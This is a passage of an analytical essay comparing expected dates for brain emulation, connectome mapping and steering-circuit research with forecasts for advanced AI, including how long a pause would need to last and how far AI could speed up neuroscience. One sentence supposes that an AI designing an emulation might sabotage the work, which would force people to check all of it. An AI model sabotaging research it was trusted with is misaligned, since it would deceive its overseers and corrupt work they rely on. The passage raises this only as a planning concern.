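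Other findings held up in every comparison. Separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment help the fly learn, and the fly needs the measured layout of its compass circuit to keep track of which way it is facing. So the wiring does matter, but outperforming a scrambled network once is weak evidence. The same question applies to Minnick and colleagues' comparison, because both networks used the same published values. Those values came from a model without a body, so nobody had tuned them to find smells. That makes a large bias less likely, but a rewired fly might still be able to do better than 18%.

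### Fish, mice and 86 billion simplified neurons

Researchers may soon be able to compare wiring and activity directly in a single vertebrate, the larval zebrafish. The collaboration that filmed about 70,000 neurons in one larva released the recordings in March 2025 as ZAPBench, the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark. The wiring map of the same fish wasn't ready, so for now programs forecast the neurons' activity only from earlier recorded activity. Once the map is ready, researchers can give it to some programs and not others. If the wiring makes the forecasts much better, especially for kinds of activity absent from the training data, that would be about the best evidence for emulation that anyone could produce this decade.

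For mice, Schons knows only of models of parts of the brain, such as one of 50,000 neurons in a column of the visual cortex, less than a thousandth of the mouse's neurons. Human-scale simulations rely on guesses about wiring. The Fudan simulation, which took about ten hours to run five minutes of activity in 86 billion simplified neurons, used wiring guessed from an MRI scan. If each point in such a scan covers a cubic millimetre, it averages over roughly 70,000 neurons and doesn't show which of them connect.

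Zanichelli and colleagues treat human-scale runs as tests of feasibility, and this one seems to be best read that way. It showed that a supercomputer can simulate that many neurons. By the 2025 survey's standard, though, BAAIWorm's 136 neurons are closer to an emulation, because their connections were measured and biologists can compare the simulated neurons with the cells they represent.

Ruohan Zhang, who led a 2026 review of the field, makes the same point in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* Zhang's team would grade a model by how finely and completely researchers have measured the brain it represents, and by whether they can keep updating those measurements, rather than by how many neurons it has. Jianfeng Feng, of Warwick and Fudan, claims only that current models reproduce selected features of a person's brain.

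### How much activity researchers can record

Recordings would help set a model's missing values and test the model. The amount of recording needed is the number of neurons multiplied by how often the instrument samples each one. Neurons can fire in quick succession, so Schons assumes 200 samples a second.

| | Neurons | Samples per neuron each second | Total each second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the 1980s | 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
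| Optical imaging today | 1 million | 20 | 20 million |
| A whole mouse brain | 70 million | 200 | 14 billion |
| A whole human brain | 86 billion | 200 | 17.2 trillion |

Today's best recordings would need to be 700 times larger to cover a whole mouse brain, and 860,000 times larger to cover a human brain. Schons's figures imply that recordings have grown 20,000-fold since the 1980s, doubling about every three years, although he describes the improvement as a thousandfold. At that pace, recordings would cover a whole mouse brain in a little over 25 years and a human brain in about 55.

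Recording probably won't keep improving at this pace, because most of the gain came from imaging, and light scatters before it gets deep into a mammal's brain. Electrodes can go deeper, but inserting them damages tissue, and a brain can't hold billions of them. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which Byrnes cares about most, lie far below the surface. But they are small, and his plan needs recordings from chosen groups of cells there, not from the whole brain at once.

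The main alternative for a human emulation is to infer each neuron's behaviour from dead tissue, which Schons calls speculative and surprisingly underexplored. He suggests a series of increasingly large studies, probably costing tens of millions of dollars, to find out which measurements a mammal would require. He also warns that a good model of one neuron might need hundreds of molecular labels. The most anyone has managed so far in one sample of mouse brain is 23.

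### Fast activity and slow change

Everything in the fly models except learning happens within a few seconds. Scientists understand activity on this timescale fairly well. They have had good equations for the electrical behaviour of a neuron since the 1950s, and mostly lack the right values to put in them for each cell. They can test a model's predictions within an hour by stimulating the real neuron.

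The changes that store memories take minutes to weeks. They depend on chains of chemical reactions, on which genes a cell has switched on, and on the building of new proteins. Sleep, stress and hormones also affect them. Scientists often don't know the equations that describe these changes, let alone the values to put in them.

The fly's mushroom body is an exception. When a smell activates a cell there and dopamine arrives at the same time, the cell's output synapses weaken. Minnick and colleagues added this rule to their virtual fly and trained it to turn away from a smell it had previously approached. The rule worked properly only after they corrected the overactive network. Before that, each smell activated nearly the same cells, so training on one smell weakened the response to every other smell by the same amount. Because learning depends on activity, errors in a model's simulated activity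 cause errors in what it learns. The faulty learning then alters its later activity, so a small mistake could grow large over weeks.

Scanning can't reveal the rules by which a brain slowly changes, because it destroys the brain and captures a single moment. Researchers could train many mice, kill them at different times and compare the maps, but no two mice start with the same wiring. The comparison would show how synapses change on average, but not how any one synapse changed. Growing neurons in a dish allows much better control, since an experimenter can stimulate the cells for a chosen time before examining them, but a dish lacks sleep, hormones and experience. Zhang's team wants to correct a digital brain by repeatedly measuring the living original, which is impossible once that brain has been sliced for scanning.

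A frozen emulation avoids the problem by leaving out learning. It might recognise a friend or answer a question from memory, and it could hold a telephone number in mind until its attention moved on and the relevant neurons stopped firing. It could not remember the start of a long conversation or learn a new colleague's name. It also could not pick up new skills, whereas even people with severe amnesia can learn some, because much of their brain continues to change. Its activity might also soon die away or run out of control, because it would lack the slow adjustments that keep a living brain stable.

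Such a program would be a remarkable scientific instrument, but it couldn't do what the safety plans need a person to do, which is to study an unfamiliar problem for months or guard an AI for years.

### Explaining a chip and running one

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked whether researchers would understand a system if they had its complete wiring diagram, perfect recordings and the power to switch any part on or off. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles. It has 3,510 transistors, and enthusiasts had already worked out all its wiring from photographs. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip playing *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and studied it as though it were a brain and the games were its behaviour.

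"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes a test of brain research methods on a simulated chip running three video games. The researchers removed one transistor at a time, as a biologist might damage one part of a brain. Some removals stopped only one of the games. A researcher might wrongly conclude that such a transistor is specific to *Donkey Kong*, when it really performs a basic operation that the other games happen not to need. The researchers also looked for transistors whose switching followed the brightness of the screen, measured which ones switched together, and averaged the activity over regions of the chip. They found many patterns, some of which resemble published results about brains. But these patterns did not explain how the chip fetches an instruction, carries it out and stores the answer, which an engineering student can learn from a textbook.

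A supporter of emulation can reply that the simulation ran all three games from the wiring and a rule for how a transistor switches, without a theory of the chip's organisation. This illustrates Sandberg and Bostrom's premise on a small scale, since the simulation predicted the chip's behaviour although the attempt to explain it failed. Kording later contributed to the 2025 survey of brain emulation.

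The reply shows that copying without understanding is possible in principle. But it is less useful as a guide to brains, because the rule for a transistor is simple, known in advance, and fixed while the chip runs. Neuroscientists are still looking for the equivalent rules for neurons. The digital sphinx predicts how a fly walks, and the backwards copies of the fly's visual system judge motion almost as well as the correct ones, but a copy of a person must also get the internal activity right. Otherwise, nobody can rely on it in situations its builders didn't test.

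Repairing a faulty copy also requires some understanding of its circuits. Shiu and colleagues could make a good guess at why Phantom failed because biologists had spent years working out the feeding circuit. If an emulated person became irritable after a week, the cause might be a missing peptide, a wrong learning rule or the experience of waking up in a computer. Without a theory of the circuits involved, the operators would have little idea which it was.

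The chip experiment is a bigger problem for Byrnes than for supporters of emulation, because he wants an explanation. If experimenters silenced a group of cells in the hypothalamus and the animal stopped seeking company, they might have found the source of a social drive, or just the equivalent of the *Donkey Kong* transistor. Research on flies gives him some encouragement. Biologists have explained how a fly starts to feed, grooms its antennae and keeps its bearings, though all of these are much easier to observe than loneliness.

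## Expected dates for advanced AI set against expected dates for brain research

Schons gives the most detailed recent dates for brain emulation. He expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, most likely a zebrafish larva or a fruit fly, between 2029 and 2034. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

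He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse could take ten years longer, and the human could take 20 to 50 years longer, putting it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He makes no similar allowance for finishing early, so the late 2040s are closer to the early end of his range than to the middle.

Even the first step assumes that somebody spends about $100 million recording and scanning the whole brains of many insects or young fish. The mouse and human dates also assume that researchers learn to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry. Schons gives no date for copying a particular person, so the plan to copy trusted people has no date either. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human simulation is "likely a few decades away", but that article describes the survey Schons led, so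 it adds little independent support.

### How Sandberg's model reaches 2064

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used a simulation to estimate when a human emulation might arrive. He assumed that it needs enough computing power, a way to scan a brain and enough neuroscience to interpret the scan, and that it arrives when the last of these does:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

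A computer drew dates for hardware, scanning and interpretation at random 100,000 times. For hardware, each run drew the level of detail the emulation would need, usually near the electrical behaviour of neurons, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. The hardware date was the year in which that budget could afford that much detail, given a projected trend in computing prices. For scanning and interpretation, each run drew a year within the next thirty for serious work to begin. Scanning then took about ten years, give or take ten. The time for interpretation varied much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg saw no good way to estimate it.

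A quarter of the successful runs finished by 2053, half by 2064 and three-quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% finished before 2040. These percentages exclude the 20% of runs in which computers never became good enough. If those runs count as failures, the chance of an emulation by 2064 falls from 50% to 40%.

Robin Hanson complained in Overcoming Bias' *Computing Cost Floor Soon* that an earlier version of the model had computing prices approaching a permanent floor by about 2040. When Sandberg tried a trend with no floor, the median date for emulation moved later, to 2115, though removing the floor might be expected to bring it forward. This happened because the new curve followed the slow long-run improvement in computing and missed the faster progress after 2000. With the floor and an older set of price data, the median was 2059. The choice of curve and data moves the median by more than half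 a century.

Hardware arrived last in 56% of the runs of Sandberg's model, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. These figures look out of date, because at today's cloud prices his largest budget would already pay for more than a year of running a fairly detailed human emulation. Neuroscience now seems much more likely to arrive last. Sandberg warned that a breakthrough in neuroscience could come suddenly, after years of no apparent progress. He also advised treating all his dates very cautiously, since the model mostly combines his own guesses.

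### Hopes for earlier maps

Byrnes's plan needs brain maps and experiments but not emulation. In 2023 he was more hopeful about the maps, and thought it was not crazy to hope for connectomes of whole primate brains in the 2020s and whole human brains in the 2030s, if all went well.

A software engineer at the Princeton laboratory that led the work on the first adult fly-brain map thought Byrnes was wrong. The engineer's colleagues thought a mouse connectome was possible in roughly a decade, though even that was somewhat optimistic. Primate brains might be feasible within a few decades. The engineer said the obstacles were imaging and proofreading. Byrnes replied that he had been describing what was possible, not what he expected. He hoped E11 Bio's barcodes would make the tracing much easier.

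So far the engineer's dates look more accurate. Nobody had mapped a whole mouse brain by the end of 2026, which makes a primate map before 2030 close to impossible. A decade from 2023 is 2033, slightly earlier than the mid-2030s date that current scanning suggests for a mouse map.

### The events that AI forecasters are dating

Forecasters who give dates for advanced AI often define it differently. AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts several stages. An automated coder is an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep for programming than its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that the company would prefer, working alone, to the world's best human researchers working without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

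Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares the group's forecasts with those of a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The table adds forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, and OpenAI's target as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

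| Event | Date | Who gave it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 | Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures, April 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Kokotajlo and his colleagues, November 2026 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | The same group, November 2026 |
| An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | Target of March 2028 | OpenAI |
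| "Weakly general" AI, which has to pass a short list of tests | Median of August 2028 | Metaculus, July 2026 |
| General AI, whose tests include assembling a model car | Median of October 2032 | Metaculus, July 2026 |
| Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 | AI Impacts survey, 2023 |
| AI that beats top-tenth professionals at non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 |
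| Machines that could fully automate every occupation | 50% chance by 2116 | AI Impacts survey, 2023 |

Some well-known forecasts are too vague for the table. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, and Lee asks how anyone will score it. By its own scoring, the review got two of its ten predictions for the previous year right, five partly right and three wrong. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimated chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia.

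### How quickly the early forecasts have moved

In August 2026 AI Futures Project published a simple way to date the automated coder. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Call this speed-up *u*, so that *u* = 1 means no help at all. The method assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final speed-up of 20:

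5 months × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives spring 2028 for the automated coder. The date is not very sensitive to the starting point. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible figure for the present speed-up, and starting there would delay the automated coder until spring 2030. A doubling time of three and a half months, which he derives from surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic, would bring it forward to late 2027. The method assumes that the trend continues.

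By April 2026, Kokotajlo had already moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A bigger change followed in November, after METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that the company's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

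Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was already making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times faster. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of reaching that speedup by November at less than 4%. Eli Lifland moved his median date for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

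The new evidence covers only one company over one year. Anthropic removed a lot of detail from METR's report before publication, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Several of their extrapolations point to 2027 or 2028, but these rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support for those dates than it looks.

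The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasters have moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. But without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. On either view, such an AI could arrive before Schons's earliest date for a fly.

### Why the medians are more than twenty years apart

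Wording explains part of the gap. In the AI Impacts survey, the median date for machines that can do every task was 69 years earlier than the date for machines that can automate every occupation, though the two events are nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Because wording can change the answer that much, a difference of a few years between surveys that ask about different things means little.

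The AI Futures forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, while panel members could allow for delays from regulation, war or a financial crash. The panel answered in April and May, six months before METR's report, so some members would presumably give earlier dates now.

The two groups still disagree about timing. Top-expert-dominating AI requires at least as much skill as the panel's definition of AGI, yet Kokotajlo and his colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's median date for AGI is 2050. The panel's limit on cost probably can't explain a gap of two decades. More likely, the two groups disagree about whether AI that automates AI research will quickly produce AI that can do everything else.

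Advanced AI, as defined here, only has to match people in most intellectual work, so even someone who trusts the panel should expect it somewhat before 2050.

### Which brain milestones could come first

The table compares each brain milestone with four possible dates for advanced AI. The year 2028 is close to the AI Futures forecasts, and 2032 is close to the forecast for the harder Metaculus question. The year 2040 falls between the early and late forecasts, and 2055 is slightly later than the panel's median.

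| Brain milestone | Expected date | AI in 2028 | AI in 2032 | AI in 2040 | AI in 2055 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or zebrafish emulation | 2029–2034 | AI first | Too close to call | Brain first | Brain first |
| Whole mouse connectome | Mid-2030s | AI first | AI first, probably | Brain first | Brain first |
| Mouse emulation | 2030s, perhaps 2040s | AI first | AI first, probably | Too close to call | Brain first |
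| Whole human connectome | 2040s or later | AI first | AI first | AI first, probably | Too close to call |
| Generic human emulation | Late 2040s to 2090s | AI first | AI first | AI first, probably | Too close to call |
| Emulation of a particular person | No date | AI first | AI first | AI first | AI first, probably |

Steering circuits don't fit in the table because researchers can explain them one at a time. At Byrnes's estimate of about ten cell groups a year, researchers would describe another 20 by the end of 2028, 60 by 2032, 140 by 2040 and 290 by 2055, out of a few thousand. But Byrnes doesn't need all of them, and a laboratory could start with the groups that seem most relevant to affection or compassion. This is the only brain research here that could give him something useful before 2030, though only a few findings rather than a finished theory.

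Most researchers expect the first human-level AI to be something other than an emulation, according to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* Hanson, an exception, believed as of 2024 that emulated people would arrive before other cheap human-level AI. He guesses that emulation will arrive within a century, and he puts it first because he expects other AI to take a very long time, perhaps more than a century.

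### An illustrative calculation

The chance that a human emulation comes first depends on the whole range of possible AI dates, and a simple calculation shows how. Its inputs are invented for illustration. Suppose advanced AI arrives in 2032, 2040 or 2055, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the chance of a working human emulation by those years is 0, 0.05 and 0.45. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives

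(0.5 × 0) + (0.3 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.45) = 0.105, or 10.5%.

Nine of the 10.5 percentage points come from the case in which AI arrives in 2055. Even if a human emulation were certain by that year, the total would rise only to 21.5%. Anyone who funds emulation in the hope that it will arrive first is therefore relying mostly on AI arriving late.

| Change to the inputs | Weights for AI in 2032, 2040, 2055 | Chance of emulation by then | Emulation first |
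|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0.05, 0.45 | 10.5% |
| Sandberg's main model for emulation | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0.024, 0.29 | 6.5% |
| Earlier AI | 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 0, 0.05, 0.45 | 3% |
| Later AI | 0.15, 0.25, 0.6 | 0, 0.05, 0.45 | 28% |
| Emulation must arrive five years before AI | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0.01, 0.3 | 6.3% |

The 0.29 is an estimate from the dates by which 25% and 50% of Sandberg's successful runs had finished. The last row matters because an emulation that starts running a month before advanced AI arrives would have little time to help with it.

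The original 10.5% is probably too high. Its figure of 0.45 for 2055 is well above the main result of Sandberg's model, even with the runs that never succeed left out. The latest evidence on the speed of AI progress also supports putting more weight on early dates. Someone who trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's panel could defend a figure above 20%, but would have to explain why METR's findings should not change it much.

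### What happens if the two dates are linked

The calculation uses the same chance of emulation by 2055 regardless of why AI has taken so long. That is a strong assumption, because some events would affect the arrival dates of both AI and emulation.

A long recession or a war over chip factories could delay AI until 2055 and would probably also cut funding for brain research. The chance of emulation by 2055, given that AI has taken that long, might then be 0.25 instead of 0.45, which would lower the total from 10.5% to 6.5%. Progress in brain research could also link the two dates, if partial emulations helped developers build AI. Emulation would then tend to be nearly complete, but not finished, when AI arrived.

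Other causes would delay AI while speeding up brain research. Governments might stop AI development and move some of the talent and money into neuroscience. If that raised the chance of emulation by 2055 to 65% in the worlds where AI is late, the total would be 14.5%. A technical stall in AI might have a similar but smaller effect if investors began to look to the brain for ideas.

It isn't obvious which kind of link is stronger. But a funder needs to know how brain research would be going if AI had taken until 2055. An average forecast for emulation doesn't show this, because it doesn't account for why AI was late.

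### How long a pause would have to last

A pause in AI development would have to cover the years between when AI would otherwise arrive and when the brain milestone is reached. The table gives that gap for three AI dates. It assumes that the mouse connectome is completed in 2035, that "the late 2040s" means 2048, and that the pause doesn't change the pace of brain research.

| Brain milestone | AI otherwise due in 2028 | AI otherwise due in 2032 | AI otherwise due in 2040 |
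|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or zebrafish emulation | 1–6 years | 0–2 years | None |
| Whole mouse connectome | 7 years | 3 years | None |
| Mouse emulation in the 2030s | 2–11 years | 0–7 years | None |
| Human emulation, on Schons's main date | 20 years | 16 years | 8 years |
| Human emulation, on Sandberg's median | 36 years | 32 years | 24 years |
| Human emulation, with Schons's added delays | 40–70 years | 36–66 years | 28–58 years |

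These are minimum figures, because emulated researchers would need time to do their work and a mouse map would be only the start of the experiments Byrnes wants. Adding five years for either would extend a seven-year pause to twelve.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has since published a second essay on what AI legislation should contain.

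Suppose the slowdown delayed advanced AI by a year or two. If AI would otherwise arrive in 2028, a two-year delay might allow enough time for a fly emulation on the fastest schedule, but a mouse connectome would still be five years away and a human emulation at least eighteen. The delay would help mouse mapping most if AI were otherwise due in 2033 or 2034, just before the map. In the illustrative calculation, delaying every AI date by two years would add only one or two percentage points to the chance that a human emulation comes first.

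Slowing AI down also gains less time the closer AI already is. If developers would need *T* more years at full speed and instead work at a fraction *s* of that speed, the delay is

(1/s − 1) × T

Halving the speed of AI development would delay advanced AI by two years if two years of work remain, and by fifteen if fifteen remain. With two years of work left, the twenty-year delay that Schons's main date requires would mean working at one-eleventh of full speed. A moderate slowdown could therefore help a human emulation arrive first only if AI was already far off. If AI is as close as Kokotajlo and his colleagues think, governments would have to stop development almost completely for two decades or more.

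## How fast advanced AI could finish the brain research itself

A human emulation would need a twenty-year pause only if brain research continued at its present pace. If advanced AI arrives first, researchers could use it to study the brain and might finish in a year or two work that would otherwise take until the late 2040s. If so, there would be little point in hurrying brain research now. How much time AI would save depends on how much of the remaining work is thinking and computing, which it can speed up, and how much is growing cells, soaking tissue and running microscopes.

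### What AI can speed up

| Work | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing tissue | Choosing chemicals, planning trials | Fixing, staining and swelling the tissue |
| Imaging | Deciding where to look closely | Building and running the microscopes |
| Tracing and proofreading | Nearly all of it | Checks on unfamiliar tissue |
| Recording from living animals | Identifying neurons in films, choosing stimuli | Breeding, surgery, waiting for the behaviour |
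| Learning the rules of plasticity | Experiment design, simulation, model fitting | Growing neurons, waiting for synapses to change |
| Testing an emulation | Writing and adjusting the program | Watching a real animal for comparison |

Tracing has changed the most. People still had to cut and image the tissue for the male fly map, but the reconstruction depended almost entirely on AI, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. One program smoothed over the narrow gaps left by cutting, and another followed each neuron through the images. People then proofread the result.

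AI also speeds up the analysis of films of living animals. In 2022, trained members of Steven Flavell's laboratory at MIT needed up to five hours to label the neurons in one recording of a worm. A graduate student took only days to write the first version of a program to do this, according to Technology Networks' *AI Tools Help Track Neurons in Moving Subjects*. The program shortens the labelling, but making the recording still takes as long as before.

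In October 2026, researchers at OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research announced that 1,946 AI agents had turned existing mouse-brain results into leads for laboratory tests in 32 minutes. Testing those leads takes far longer. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) points out that the researchers' preprint does not show a wider gain in scientific productivity.

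SmartEM, from Harvard and MIT, speeds up a physical step, scanning with an electron microscope. It uses machine learning to guide the scan so that the microscope spends most of its time on important details. Its developers say this makes scanning seven times faster (Harvard Gazette, *Want to speed brain research?*, 2026). SmartEM is for common single-beam microscopes, which its developers hope will eventually match rare machines that cost millions of dollars. A project that already owns those machines may gain less.

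None of these results measures how much faster a whole brain project would go. If a project needs *S* years of analysis followed by *P* years of physical work, and AI speeds up the analysis by a factor of *k*, the project takes

T = S/k + P

Suppose a ten-year project consists of six years of analysis and four of laboratory work. Making the analysis a hundred times faster would cut the total to just over four years. Researchers would have to speed up the laboratory work too to shorten the project much further.

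Schons doubts that the gains from AI will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps. Much of the skill involved is also hard to write down and takes years to learn in the laboratory. Jain and Lichtman are more hopeful. They expect AI to recognise cell types and some molecular features in plain electron microscope images, and to estimate missing values such as synaptic strengths from recordings of some of the cells in a mapped piece of tissue. If this works, software could replace some staining and recording, but researchers would first have to train it on tissue for which they had both the images and measurements of the missing values. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) likewise names experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

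### From advanced AI to a human emulation

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* assumes that after advanced AI arrived, it would make tracing and proofreading almost free, and that somebody would spend about $10 billion on equipment.

| Stage | Time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Two to four successive batches of cultured neurons, each of which takes 1–3 months to mature |
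| Scan, emulate and test a mouse | 2–4 months | At least one or two attempts, each lasting weeks to months |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing, imaging and reconstructing the tissue |

The order of these steps is hard to change. Researchers can't use a mouse emulation to test rules for how neurons change until they have worked some out, and nobody should scan a person before the method has worked on a mouse. Scanning destroys the brain, so if a volunteer's scan turned out to lack an important molecular label, researchers couldn't repeat it.

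These ranges add up to 7 to 20 months. The memo's very optimistic estimate is roughly six months, if simulations replace most of the experiments and everything works the first time. Its more realistic estimate is more than a year. But the delay given in its opening summary is several years. The stages would take that long only if researchers also test the method on monkeys or have to repeat a lot of work.

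Some steps will probably have to be repeated, though. If the process has thirty steps and each has a one-in-five chance of failing once, an average of six will fail. If each failure delays the project by a month, the project will take half a year longer.

The memo's estimate also starts from a superintelligent AI. An AI that only matched good scientists would take longer to find the right experiments, and it would need people or robots to carry them out. The author largely accepts Schons's dates for a world without advanced AI, so the two disagree less than the estimates of "about a year" and "the late 2040s" suggest.

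If the estimate is roughly right, a pause that began after advanced AI arrived could last perhaps one or two years instead of twenty. Governments could stop further AI development but keep using the AI they had for brain research. But they would be relying on AI to design the emulation when they thought AI too dangerous to develop further. If people had to check all its work for sabotage, the research could go only as fast as the checking, as in Shulman's plan for untrustworthy emulations.

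### How firm the physical limits are

The estimate that neurons take one to three months to mature comes from an appendix written mostly by Claude, which gives no source for it. It is plausible for human neurons grown from stem cells. The memo calls it a hard minimum, but a laboratory that started a new batch every week would always have mature neurons ready. It would wait only for cells that needed a new genetic change. The speed of the process under study is a firmer limit, because an experimenter who wants to know what a synapse does over four weeks has to watch it for four weeks.

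The memo also says that preparing the tissue would take at least several weeks, but its own appendix doesn't support this. The plan there is to cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. The listed steps, from embedding a block in gel to staining it once, take about 34 hours. The appendix then allows 6.5 hours for imaging, which is how long the LICONN test took for a thousandth of a block. A whole block would take 6,500 hours, or about nine months. With the optics that are 56 times faster, it would take

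6,500 hours ÷ 56 ≈ 116 hours,

or nearly five days. Each block would therefore need about a week in all, plus the time to fix the whole brain beforehand, which the appendix leaves out.

The scan takes months mainly because there are so many blocks. Finishing in three months would take 64,000 of the faster microscopes, with components costing $3.2–6.4 billion. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, and on the memo's fastest schedule the new ones would have to be ready about five months after advanced AI arrived. Handling the tissue would take 1.8 to 3 million hours of work, or 3,600 to 6,000 people working for three months. Robots could do much of this, but manufacturers would have to build them too. Factories could start building the equipment while researchers studied neurons, but the supply of lasers, cameras and precision parts could easily delay the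 scan.

A superintelligent AI might invent a better way to scan. The memo's author doubts this, because any method would have to pick out details of about 15 nanometres throughout 1.2 litres of tissue. Scans of living brains are too coarse or too shallow. X-rays can show details smaller than 40 nanometres in dead tissue without slicing it, but so far only in samples tens of micrometres across. At the current speed, imaging a human brain this way would take millions of years.

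### The cost of learning how neurons change

Learning the rules of plasticity is the stage with the least certain cost. To make one measurement, a laboratory grows a neuron of a known type, stimulates it, waits a chosen time and then chemically fixes it to examine its molecules. Fixing kills the cell, so each measurement captures only one moment. The memo estimates the cost at $30 to $100 a measurement once the equipment is in place. The total depends mostly on how many measurements researchers need, which nobody knows.

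| Measurements | Microscopes running for a year | Total cost | What the number would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | About $5 million | 10 for each type of neuron |
| 1 million | 60 | About $100 million | 1,000 for each type |
| 10 million | 600 | $0.5–1 billion | 10,000 for each type |
| 100 million | 6,000 | $5–10 billion | 100 for each pair of types |
| 10 billion | 600,000 | $0.5–1 trillion | 10,000 for each pair of types |

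The last column assumes 1,000 types of neuron, the memo's upper figure for the human brain. Pairing each sending type with each receiving type gives a million pairs. For comparison, researchers used roughly 100 recordings to work out the classic rule for how the timing of spikes changes one type of synapse. Detailed models of single chemical pathways have been fitted to between 1,000 and 10,000 measurements.

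A million measurements might therefore be enough if each type of neuron follows its own rule regardless of which cells it connects to. If the rule depends on both cells, the number could be closer to 100 million, and the experiments would cost more than the memo's estimate of about $4 billion for the human scan. Many types never connect to each other, which would lower the number, but the effects of hormones and neuromodulators could raise it. Nobody has tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron.

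Advanced AI might replace many of these experiments with simulations of the molecules inside a synapse. In 2025, researchers simulated one chain of reactions in a dendritic spine, a tiny bump on a neuron that receives signals through a synapse. Simulating ten seconds of biological time took about 2,400 processor-hours, so an hour would take about 860,000. The memo estimates that simulating one measurement of plasticity would cost $20,000 to $2 million, even with efficient use of AI chips. A million of these simulations would take between four days and fourteen months on the equivalent of 100 million H100s, the memo's forecast for the world's supply at the end of 2027.

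A simulation also shows every moment, while an experiment on real neurons shows only the last, so researchers might need 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than experiments. An AI could reduce the cost of simulation further by writing faster programs, but it can't make a real synapse change faster. Today's prices are therefore a poor guide to what simulation would cost after advanced AI. Researchers would still want at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

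### A mouse map and the steering circuits

After advanced AI arrives, a mouse connectome could come much sooner than a human emulation. If the faster optics work in greatly expanded tissue, roughly 70 to 80 microscopes could image a mouse brain in a month. If tracing were also nearly free, a laboratory that already had the microscopes might finish the map within a few months.

Explaining the steering circuits would probably take longer, because experimenters have to switch cells on and off in living animals. A mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks, and the pups need about two months to grow up. If each round of experiments takes three months and a circuit needs four rounds, explaining it takes a year. Laboratories could study many circuits at once, but each would still take a year.

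### Waiting or starting now

The memo's author thinks most early work will turn out to be unnecessary because AI will redo it better. The author guesses that everything the field does before advanced AI arrives would shorten the delay afterward by about two weeks if AI is three years away, and by three months if it is twenty years away. An extra $100 million would save about a week, also a guess. The author argues that the field is too small to spend a lot of money quickly, and that a mouse map made now might lack molecular labels that later prove necessary. Finishing the map early also might not help if the AI could scan a mouse while it was still working out how neurons change.

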